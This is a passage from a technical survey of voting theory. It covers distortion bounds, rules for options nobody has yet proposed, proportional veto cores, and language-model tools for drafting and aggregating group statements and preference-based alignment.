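The same result covers many ways of weighing inequality. Cai and colleagues state it for every monotone symmetric norm, meaning a norm that never falls when somebody's cost rises and doesn't depend on who bears which cost. One example is the square root of the sum of squared costs.

The extra 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose 99 voters are at distance 1 from both options, and the hundredth is at distance 3 from the winner and 1 from the loser. The social cost is 102 for the winner and 100 for the loser, but the worst-off voter's cost is three times what it would have been if the loser had won. Goel and colleagues show that a factor of 3 for the worst-off voter is always consistent with the rankings unless every voter ranks the winner first.

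By this standard, Plurality Veto no longer has a better guarantee than Copeland's rule. The theorem gives Plurality Veto a fairness ratio of at most 5, the same bound that *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) had already proved for Copeland's rule. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019), which introduced the rule with distortion 2 + √5, also reports that the rule's lower distortion does not give it a better fairness bound.

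The guarantee is stronger if the town can build at any household's front door. Let g be the longest walk any household has when the library is at the site that makes this longest walk as short as possible. If the library is at household i's door, household j walks d(i, j), which is at most the sum of the two households' distances to that best site, and so at most 2g. On the street, the household at 3 walks 7 to a library at 10, while the best site, at 6.5, gives a longest walk of 3.5. This bound on the longest walk holds whichever household a random dictator rule draws, even against sites that nobody has proposed, although the same draw can be very bad for the total walk.

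### Averaging over what the rankings leave open

Gonczarowski and colleagues consider worst-case distortion too conservative. They still take the worst case over rankings but average over the values behind them, assuming that every voter's value for every option is drawn independently from one distribution between 0 and 1. They score a rule by dividing the winner's total value by the highest total of any option, so a perfect rule scores 1. The average of the inverse ratio could be infinite even for well-behaved distributions.

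They consider an official who chooses a rule for years to come, while the population changes. The official doesn't know the distribution, so the rule should not depend on it. With two options, majority voting is the best rule for every distribution and also has the lowest worst-case distortion. With m options, they propose binomial voting, which gives an option in a voter's kth place as many points as there are ways to choose k or more items out of m. For three options, this is 7 points for first place, 4 for second and 1 for third.

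The points an option gets from a voter are proportional to the chance that the voter values it above the distribution's median. Each value has an even chance of lying above the median, and the option in kth place does if at least k of the m values do. With three options, the chances for first, second and third place are 7/8, 4/8 and 1/8. Binomial voting therefore elects the option that the largest number of voters can be expected to value above the median. If the median is ν, the winner's expected total value is at least ν/2 times the highest that any rule could get from the same rankings, or a quarter of it when the median is 0.5.

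In the five-household variation on the crossroads example, each household ranks its own outer plot first and the crossroads second. Binomial voting gives the crossroads 285 points and no outer plot more than 231, so it elects the crossroads, which Plurality Veto can't elect.

Binomial voting does badly when a proposer can influence the ballot. Suppose 99 households live beside West and one beside East. Against East alone, West wins easily. The owner of East then puts eight more plots up for sale next door, all slightly less convenient than East for everybody. With ten options, first place is worth 1,023 points and second place 1,013. East is second for 99 households and beats West by 101,310 points to 101,278, although its social cost is 99 times as high. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for binomial voting, which assumes that values are independent. Under that assumption, a voter's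 second choice out of ten is usually almost as good as the first, but here the households beside West get nothing comparable from their second choice.

Binomial voting thus needs no knowledge of how many options there will be or how much people will like them, but it needs new options to be independent draws rather than copies of old ones. Average-case results also have worst cases. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that the rule with the highest expected total value nearly maximises their ratio if the distribution is fixed and there are enough voters. If the distribution may depend on the numbers of voters and options, that rule can be almost as bad as picking an option at random.

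### Using a forecast without trusting it

A town that knows roughly where people live can often guess which plot is best. Berger, Feldman and colleagues design a rule that uses such a guess and still has a worst-case bound if the guess is wrong (*Learning-Augmented Metric Distortion via (p,q)-Veto Core*, 2023). The rule resembles Plurality Veto, but gives the guessed option extra weight before the vetoes begin.

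With two options, the bounds follow from the formula for majorities, 2/p − 1, where p is the winner's share of the votes. Suppose the predicted option needs only a third of the votes to win. If the prediction is wrong, the winner still has at least a third of the votes, so the ratio is at most 5. If the prediction is right but the voters overrule it, the winner has more than two thirds, so the ratio is below 2. In the vote between West and East, the town would predict East, which would win with two votes out of five, and the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.

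The organisers decide how much to rely on the prediction. If they accept a worst case of B, where B is more than 3, the bound for a correct prediction is (B + 3)/(B − 1). A worst case of 4 gives 7/3, and a worst case of 5 gives 2. Berger and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off, even with a prediction of every distance between voters and options. The bound rises gradually as the prediction gets worse. With B = 5, it is 2 plus half the distance between the predicted option and the best one, measured in units of the voters' average distance to the best one, up to a maximum of 5.

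The town can adopt this rule and fix B before it knows any options. The prediction has to name an option on the ballot, so the forecaster can make it only once the list is complete. The bound of B applies even if a landowner bribes the forecaster.

### What happens in real contests

Anagnostides and colleagues tested whether minimising distortion changes results in practice. They compared the official winner of each of ten contests with published rankings to the option that has the lowest worst-case ratio for that ballot.

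Five were Eurovision Song Contest finals, from 2004 to 2008. The voters were 36 to 43 countries, the options were 24 or 25 finalists, and each country's points gave its top ten in order. The calculation placed each finalist at distance zero from its own song. The official winner also had the lowest worst-case ratio in all five years, between 1.18 and 1.41. The official and distortion rankings often differed in lower places. In 2005, Malta and Romania officially came second and third, while the distortion ranking put Switzerland and Moldova there.

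The other five were the Formula One seasons from 2016 to 2020. Each race counted as a voter that ranked the drivers in finishing order. In four of the five seasons, the champion had the lowest ratio, between 1.67 and 2.2. In 2016, Nico Rosberg won the title with 385 points to Lewis Hamilton's 380, but Hamilton had the lower ratio, 2.83 to Rosberg's 3.

In these contests, a low-distortion rule nearly always picked the same winner as the points system, and in most years that winner's guarantee was far better than the general bound of 3. Ten contests are a small sample, and the experiments can't show which winner was better in the one disputed season, because nobody knows the true costs. A race doesn't have costs, and a country's Eurovision points already combine the votes of many people. Worst-case bounds are meant for situations where somebody chooses the alternatives to exploit the rule,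 and nobody chose these finalists and drivers that way.

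## What can be promised about unknown options without a metric?

Without the triangle inequality, nothing limits how much better a new option can be than the existing ones, as in the example of the three friends choosing a film. Researchers who don't want to assume a metric therefore either accept a weaker guarantee than a bound on cost or make other assumptions, such as about how often each option comes up or which features it can have.

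### Which options could still win

Thirteen colleagues vote on a date for a meeting, and the date with the most first places wins. Six put Monday first, four Tuesday and three Wednesday. Then the meeting room becomes free on Thursday, and nobody knows how the voters feel about it. *New Candidates Welcome!* (Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, 2011) shows how to use vote counts like these to determine which of the original options can still win.

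Monday can still finish first, for instance if nobody switches to Thursday. Tuesday can tie for first if two of Monday's supporters switch, because the scores are then 4, 4, 3 and 2. Wednesday can't, because three of Monday's supporters and one of Tuesday's would have to switch to bring both dates down to three votes, and Thursday would then have four. With two new dates, the four switchers could split evenly between them, and Wednesday could tie for first. In general, an option with s first places can still win or tie after k newcomers arrive if k × s is at least the sum of the other options' leads over it. Monday leads Wednesday by 3 votes and Tuesday leads it by 1, for a total of 4, while k × s is 3 with one newcomer and 6 with two.

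Thursday can always win, since everyone may turn out to like it best. The original options are therefore rarely certain to win, but the calculation can still rule some out. The organiser can release Wednesday's room, and an applicant whose grant proposal can no longer win can immediately send it elsewhere.

Xia, Lang and Monnot proved in *Possible Winners When New Alternatives Join* (2011) that this modest question is NP-complete for a version of Copeland's rule, even with a small fixed number of newcomers. This means that no known method answers it quickly for all large sets of ballots. They add that this difficulty can protect against a chair who wants to help a favourite by adding options, because the chair can't easily work out how many to add.

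Under approval voting, in which voters approve as many options as they like, an option that trails now can never catch up with the leader if newcomers don't change anyone's view of the old options. But newcomers may change those views. Xia and colleagues describe a voter who dislikes red meat and approves tofu and fish, but not chicken, and who may find chicken acceptable once beef and mutton join the menu. If voters can lower their standards in this way, one unattractive newcomer is enough to let any original option tie for first place, because every voter might now approve that option.

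If the town knows only rankings, the metric assumption would limit how much worse than the best option the winner can be. It would not rule out any possible winners, because any rankings of old and new options together fit some metric space.

A committee can do more if it can list every option that might come up, even if it doesn't know which will be available. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) describes boards that meet too rarely to make each decision themselves, so they rank all the potential options in advance and tell executives to take the highest-ranked one available. A hiring committee does the same when it ranks applicants without knowing who would accept the job. If the committee's majority preferences form a cycle, however, the ranking depends on the order of the votes, which gives the chair considerable power even if the chair doesn't know how members will vote. The ranking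 also leaves out any option that nobody thought to list.

### A rule for yes-or-no questions

A group may know the form of its future decisions without knowing what they will be about. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) consider a group that chooses a rule for a series of yes-or-no questions before seeing any of them. Each member wants the outcome to match their own vote as often as possible. How often that happens depends on how members' opinions will divide on the questions, which the group also doesn't know.

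Nakada and colleagues call a rule robust if, under every probability distribution of the members' votes, at least one member agrees with the outcome more than half the time. If a rule fails this test, then under some distribution the group could reverse every outcome and no member would be on the winning side less often.

With nine members, simple majority rule guarantees that at least one member agrees with at least 5/9 of the outcomes. Every outcome has at least five members on its side, so members agree with at least 5/9 of the outcomes on average, and at least one member must be at or above the average. A rule that requires six votes in favour does not guarantee this. Suppose every proposal gets exactly five votes in favour, each time from a random five members. All the proposals fail, and each member is on the winning side only 4/9 of the time.

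The robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. Each member has a weight of zero or more, and the side with the greater total weight wins. The winning side always has more than half the weight, so the weighted average of the members' rates of agreement with the outcome is above one half. At least one member must therefore agree with the outcome more than half the time. If all members count equally, the only such rule is simple majority voting with an odd number of voters.

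The test has to apply the same distribution to every member, because people can support a rule for incompatible reasons. If the supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them, both sides will support a two-thirds rule, even though at least one side must be wrong about how many voters agree with it.

Robustness is a weak requirement. A rule that always follows one particular member satisfies it, since that member can have all the weight. Robustness also ignores how much people care, so majority voting satisfies it despite electing the hall with steps over the hall with the ramp.

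### A probability for every possible option

For decisions with more than two options, a town could describe the unknown options by a probability distribution. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses such a distribution to decide how much influence each minority deserves. Its criterion extends the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981 for ballots with finitely many options.

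A coalition T blocks an option a if there is a set S of options that every member of T prefers to a, and

probability of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

where |T| is the number of members, n the number of voters and ε a small tolerance. With ε at 1 per cent, a coalition of 30 per cent of the voters can block an option if there are others with a combined probability of more than 71 per cent that all of its members prefer. A coalition of 60 per cent needs only 41 per cent, and the whole electorate needs just over 1 per cent. The ε-proportional veto core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

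Some tolerance is necessary, because if there are infinitely many options and every voter prefers each one to the one before it, the whole electorate can block every option when ε = 0. With any positive ε, the core always contains options with a total probability of at least ε. To see why, let each voter in turn strike out their least favourite remaining options, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/n. Options with a total probability of ε survive. Suppose a coalition T could block a survivor a using a set S. Every member of T prefers S to a, so they would have struck out a before anything in S. Since a survived, they struck out nothing in S. They struck out options with a total probability of |T| × (1 − ε)/n, which leaves at most 1 − |T|/n + ε for S, too little to block a.

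This procedure resembles Plurality Veto, but an option's protection from vetoes depends on how often the distribution produces it rather than on how many voters rank it first.

#### How many options to look at

Chooi and colleagues find an option in the core without knowing the distribution of options. They draw options at random from that distribution, then repeatedly pick a random voter to remove their least favourite remaining option. The last one left is in the core with high probability. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of voters, but it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 options and about the same number of questions to voters. If voters could only compare two options at a time, the procedure would take about 58 million comparisons.

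No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose voters are split evenly between two options, and one option is drawn slightly more often than the other. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, only the more frequent option is in the core. Finding out which one that is resembles telling a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 49 per cent of the time, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Drawing an option from the core without being able to identify it is much easier. When ε is 0.1, thirty draws include at least one core option with 95 per cent probability.

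#### Options that rarely come up

Voters can block almost nothing with an option that the distribution rarely produces. If an excellent plot has a probability of one in a thousand and ε is 1 per cent, even a unanimous town can't use that plot alone to block a poor one. The guarantee therefore covers broad groups of options but may not cover a single unexpected discovery.

The same feature protects minorities. Chooi and colleagues imagine a text generator that produces a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. If slightly more than half the voters like the insult best, a majority rule may elect it. Under their criterion, a minority larger than 1 per cent plus ε can block the insult, because its members prefer the neutral summary produced the other 99 per cent of the time.

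The distribution therefore matters a great deal. Suppose 98 households live beside West and two beside East, and 99 per cent of the options from the distribution are close to East. The two eastern households can block West if ε is below 1 per cent. The library then goes to the eastern end, where the total walk is 49 times as long as at West, so the criterion by itself gives no constant bound on social cost.

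It does give one if the distribution draws a random resident and returns that resident's ideal point, and if the metric assumption holds. With ε = 0, the core condition lets us pair the residents, as for Plurality Veto, so that each resident v likes the chosen option a at least as much as the ideal point of their partner u. For any option x, proposed or not,

d(v, a) ≤ d(v, u) ≤ d(v, x) + d(u, x)

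and adding this up over all residents gives SC(a) ≤ 2 × SC(x).

#### Simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on fictional Americans. For each of six political topics, a language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote one statement for each of 100 people and then ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules chose winners using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. Chooi and colleagues scored each winning statement by its critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no coalition among all 100 people could block it.

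A veto rule averaged between 0 and 0.0014 on every topic, so a small sample worked much better than the worst-case formula implies. The Borda rule came next. The Schulze rule, which elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, averaged between 0.003 and 0.011. On all six topics, plurality voting did worse than picking a statement at random.

The researchers also asked a language model to write its own compromise statement. This worked well for a mixed group of voters but much less well for a group of only conservatives. The table shows the average critical ε for statements about abortion.

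| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model that knew only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model with descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The gap was smaller on the other topics. A language model also simulated the voters, so these results show how the rules behave on plausible rankings, not what real people would accept.

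### Learning from past decisions

A town may want a general policy that will also decide cases it hasn't seen. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats this as a statistical learning problem. There may be infinitely many yes-or-no issues, each with a probability that reflects its importance. The town draws issues at random, asks one random resident about each, and adopts the available policy that agrees with the most answers.

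How well this works on unseen issues depends on how flexible the policies are. Suppose the issues are building applications and each policy is a height limit. A limit that allows a 20-metre building also allows a 10-metre one, so no policy can accept the taller building and refuse the shorter. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of issues on which the policies can produce every combination of answers. For height limits, it is 1.

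With a VC dimension of D, the sample needs to contain of the order of

(D/ε²) × (log D + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's rate of agreement in the sample is then within ε of its rate among all residents and issues. The policy that does best in the sample is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best available policy. Neither the number of residents nor the number of issues appears in the formula.

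If policies can treat each application separately and there are infinitely many applications, the VC dimension is infinite, and answers about the first hundred don't help predict the next. Even with a simple policy, the guarantee is an average over issues, so a policy can do well on ordinary applications and badly on a rare one, such as a hospital. The random committees that decide yes-or-no issues one at a time avoid this problem because their members vote on the hospital when it comes up. Qiu also proves that, with three or more outcomes per issue and unrestricted policies, no method of choosing a policy from sampled answers can meet probabilistic versions of all of Arrow's conditions.

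### Asking for the best option that nobody has proposed

In the 2016 Brexit referendum, British voters could choose only between staying in the European Union and leaving it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that a vote can miss an intermediate option with much broader support. They have a large language model, a program trained to produce text, write the options.

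The method needs two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how much a person would value a statement. A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, searches all possible statements, and returns the one whose rth-highest value within the group is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement may please only one person. If r is the size of the group, the statement makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.

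Suppose 100 people want five statements that represent them. The process considers the 20th-highest value people give each possible statement and picks the statement for which this value is highest. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who value it most, then repeats with the remaining 80. The result satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. If everyone in a group of 20 or more values some statement, written or not, at a given level or higher, then at least one of them values their assigned statement at that level or higher.

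The proof starts with the first member of such a group to receive a statement. Until then, the whole group was waiting, so the query could have returned the statement they all wanted. It must therefore have returned one whose 20th-highest value was at least as high, and everyone who received it valued it at that level or above.

Fair Greedy Capture, the panel lottery, also forms groups of n/k people one at a time. It needs the distances between residents, while the process of Fish and colleagues needs accurate answers to its queries. The generative query is demanding because it must find the best of all possible statements while considering everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about preferences, the number of people in a single query must grow in proportion to the population, unless the process asks an exponential number of queries. If the VC dimension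 of people's preferences over statements is finite, random samples of a fixed size are enough.

They tried the process on abortion policy with 100 US residents, then showed the resulting five statements to 100 others. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is evidence that the statements represent people well, but it doesn't rule out a better statement.

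In a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allow for imperfect queries. If the model misjudges values or fails to find the statement with the most supporters, a weaker guarantee still holds, covering only somewhat larger groups with somewhat stronger complaints. The process can be run without knowing how large the errors are. The paper also limits the total length of the statements. If nine people out of ten share a view, that view gets nine tenths of the words.

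The guarantee is much weaker when the process chooses only one statement or one library, because only a group of all n residents is large enough to complain. The process then chooses the site that minimizes the longest walk any resident faces. On the street, this site is at 6.5, where the total walk is 14.5, compared with 12 at the church.

### Options with known features

When each voter's values add up to 1, worst-case distortion grows with the number of options. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives a bound that depends instead on the number of features, d. Each option has d nonnegative scores that add up to 1, and each voter has d nonnegative weights that also add up to 1. The voter's value for an option is the sum of each weight times the matching score. For example, a voter who gives 0.7 to quiet and 0.3 to parking values a site that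 scores 0.5 on both at 0.5.

If the scores are public, the rule keeps the highest-scoring option on each feature, then holds a plurality vote among these finalists, of which there are at most d. The bound on the winner's value assumes that every voter's weights are a mixture of the listed options' scores, so the ballot is varied enough to express what people want. Each voter gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d. Some listed option must then score at least 1/d on that feature, so the voter's favourite finalist is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner gets at least n/d votes, so its total value is at least n/d³.

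No option can have a total value above n, so the winner is within a factor of d³ of the best one. The argument assumes only one thing about the best option, that its scores also add up to 1, so it also covers options that join the list later, provided they have no new features. The factor is 27 with three features, and it becomes 64 if somebody proposes Sunday opening and this counts as a fourth. Ge and colleagues also show that the distortion of any deterministic rule grows at least in proportion to d², while the best lottery has distortion on the order of √d.

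The model requires each option's scores to add up to 1. This is a strong restriction, because it means no new option can be better than an old one on every feature. The meadow beside the village would break this rule if it were both closer and quieter than every plot for sale.

For linear values, the cost 1 − value satisfies the triangle inequality, according to Ge and colleagues, so the guarantee of a rule with distortion 3 applies to these preferences too. If the best option has an average value of 0.9, its average cost is 0.1, so the winner's average cost is at most 0.3 and its average value is at least 0.7. But if the best option has an average value of 0.6, the same calculation only limits the winner's average cost to 1.2, which rules nothing out because no option costs more than 1. The metric bound is therefore strong when some option suits nearly everyone but guarantees nothing when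 none does, while the bound on values is weak but always guarantees something.

### Systems that choose among unlimited texts

Several of these ideas come from work on language models, which can produce any text as an option. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that it isn't obvious whether the options are a few sample responses, all possible responses, or probability distributions over responses.

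The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for a statement that a group can agree on. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes it, participants write their opinions, the system drafts group statements, and the participants rank them. They then criticise the winner and rank the system's revised versions. To produce one draft, the system samples 16 statements and applies the Schulze rule to predicted rankings. Sixteen samples contain a statement from the proportional veto core for ε = 0.1 with probability at least 81 per cent, but the Schulze rule need not select it.

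According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements. It also reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) replaces the participants with AI agents that write and rank statements for them. When someone edits a statement, the system recalculates the winner, so its guarantee, like that of a fixed voting rule, covers only the current list.

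Developers also train language models on human comparisons of pairs of responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the usual method fits a score to each response and extends the scores to responses that nobody has compared. Under ideal conditions, the scores rank responses as the Borda rule does, by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. Near-copies of one response can therefore change the scores of others, just as extra plots next to East changed the result of binomial voting.

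One proposed remedy uses a metric, but only between responses. Responses in crowded regions get less weight, so adding a near-copy changes little. Because the people are not in the same space, the triangle inequality doesn't limit how poorly a new response could serve them. Extending the score to unseen responses adds another risk, because a score that must be a linear function of known features can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

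Distortion bounds for such training also rely on a model of how people make mistakes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use much the same model as Alipour and Goyal, with a parameter β for voters' accuracy. For β = 5, a lottery over responses can reach a distortion of about 2.53 with enough data, half the bound for Copeland's rule and the Borda rule. Their method achieves this bound for many overlapping groups of users at once by using different lotteries for different people. In a test with ratings of four coffees, it lowered the distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08. The responses and the benchmark both come from the same fixed list.

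### The meadow under each approach

The approaches treat the village's unlisted meadow, which is far closer to everybody than the ten plots for sale, as follows:

| Approach | What it assumes | What it promises about the meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Possible winners | Nothing about new options | The meadow could win, by any margin |
| Robust majority rule | Only yes-or-no questions | A later vote on moving to the meadow will pass; nothing about the plot already chosen |
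| Proportional veto core | A distribution over options | The village can block every plot for sale if the meadow's probability exceeds ε |
| Policy learned from samples | New cases resemble past ones | It counts in proportion to its probability |
| Generated options | A model that can search all sites | The process finds the meadow, or a site at least as good for the household that likes it least |
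| Known features | A ballot that expresses what voters want | Nothing, if no plot for sale offers closeness |
| Metric space, a random household's front door | Distances obey the triangle inequality | Expected social cost at most 2 − 2/n times the meadow's |

Only building at a villager's front door gives the village a numerical bound that holds even if no person or program has thought of the meadow. If the village can build only on the plots for sale, the metric approach guarantees nothing about the meadow either, whereas a generated list of sites might include it.
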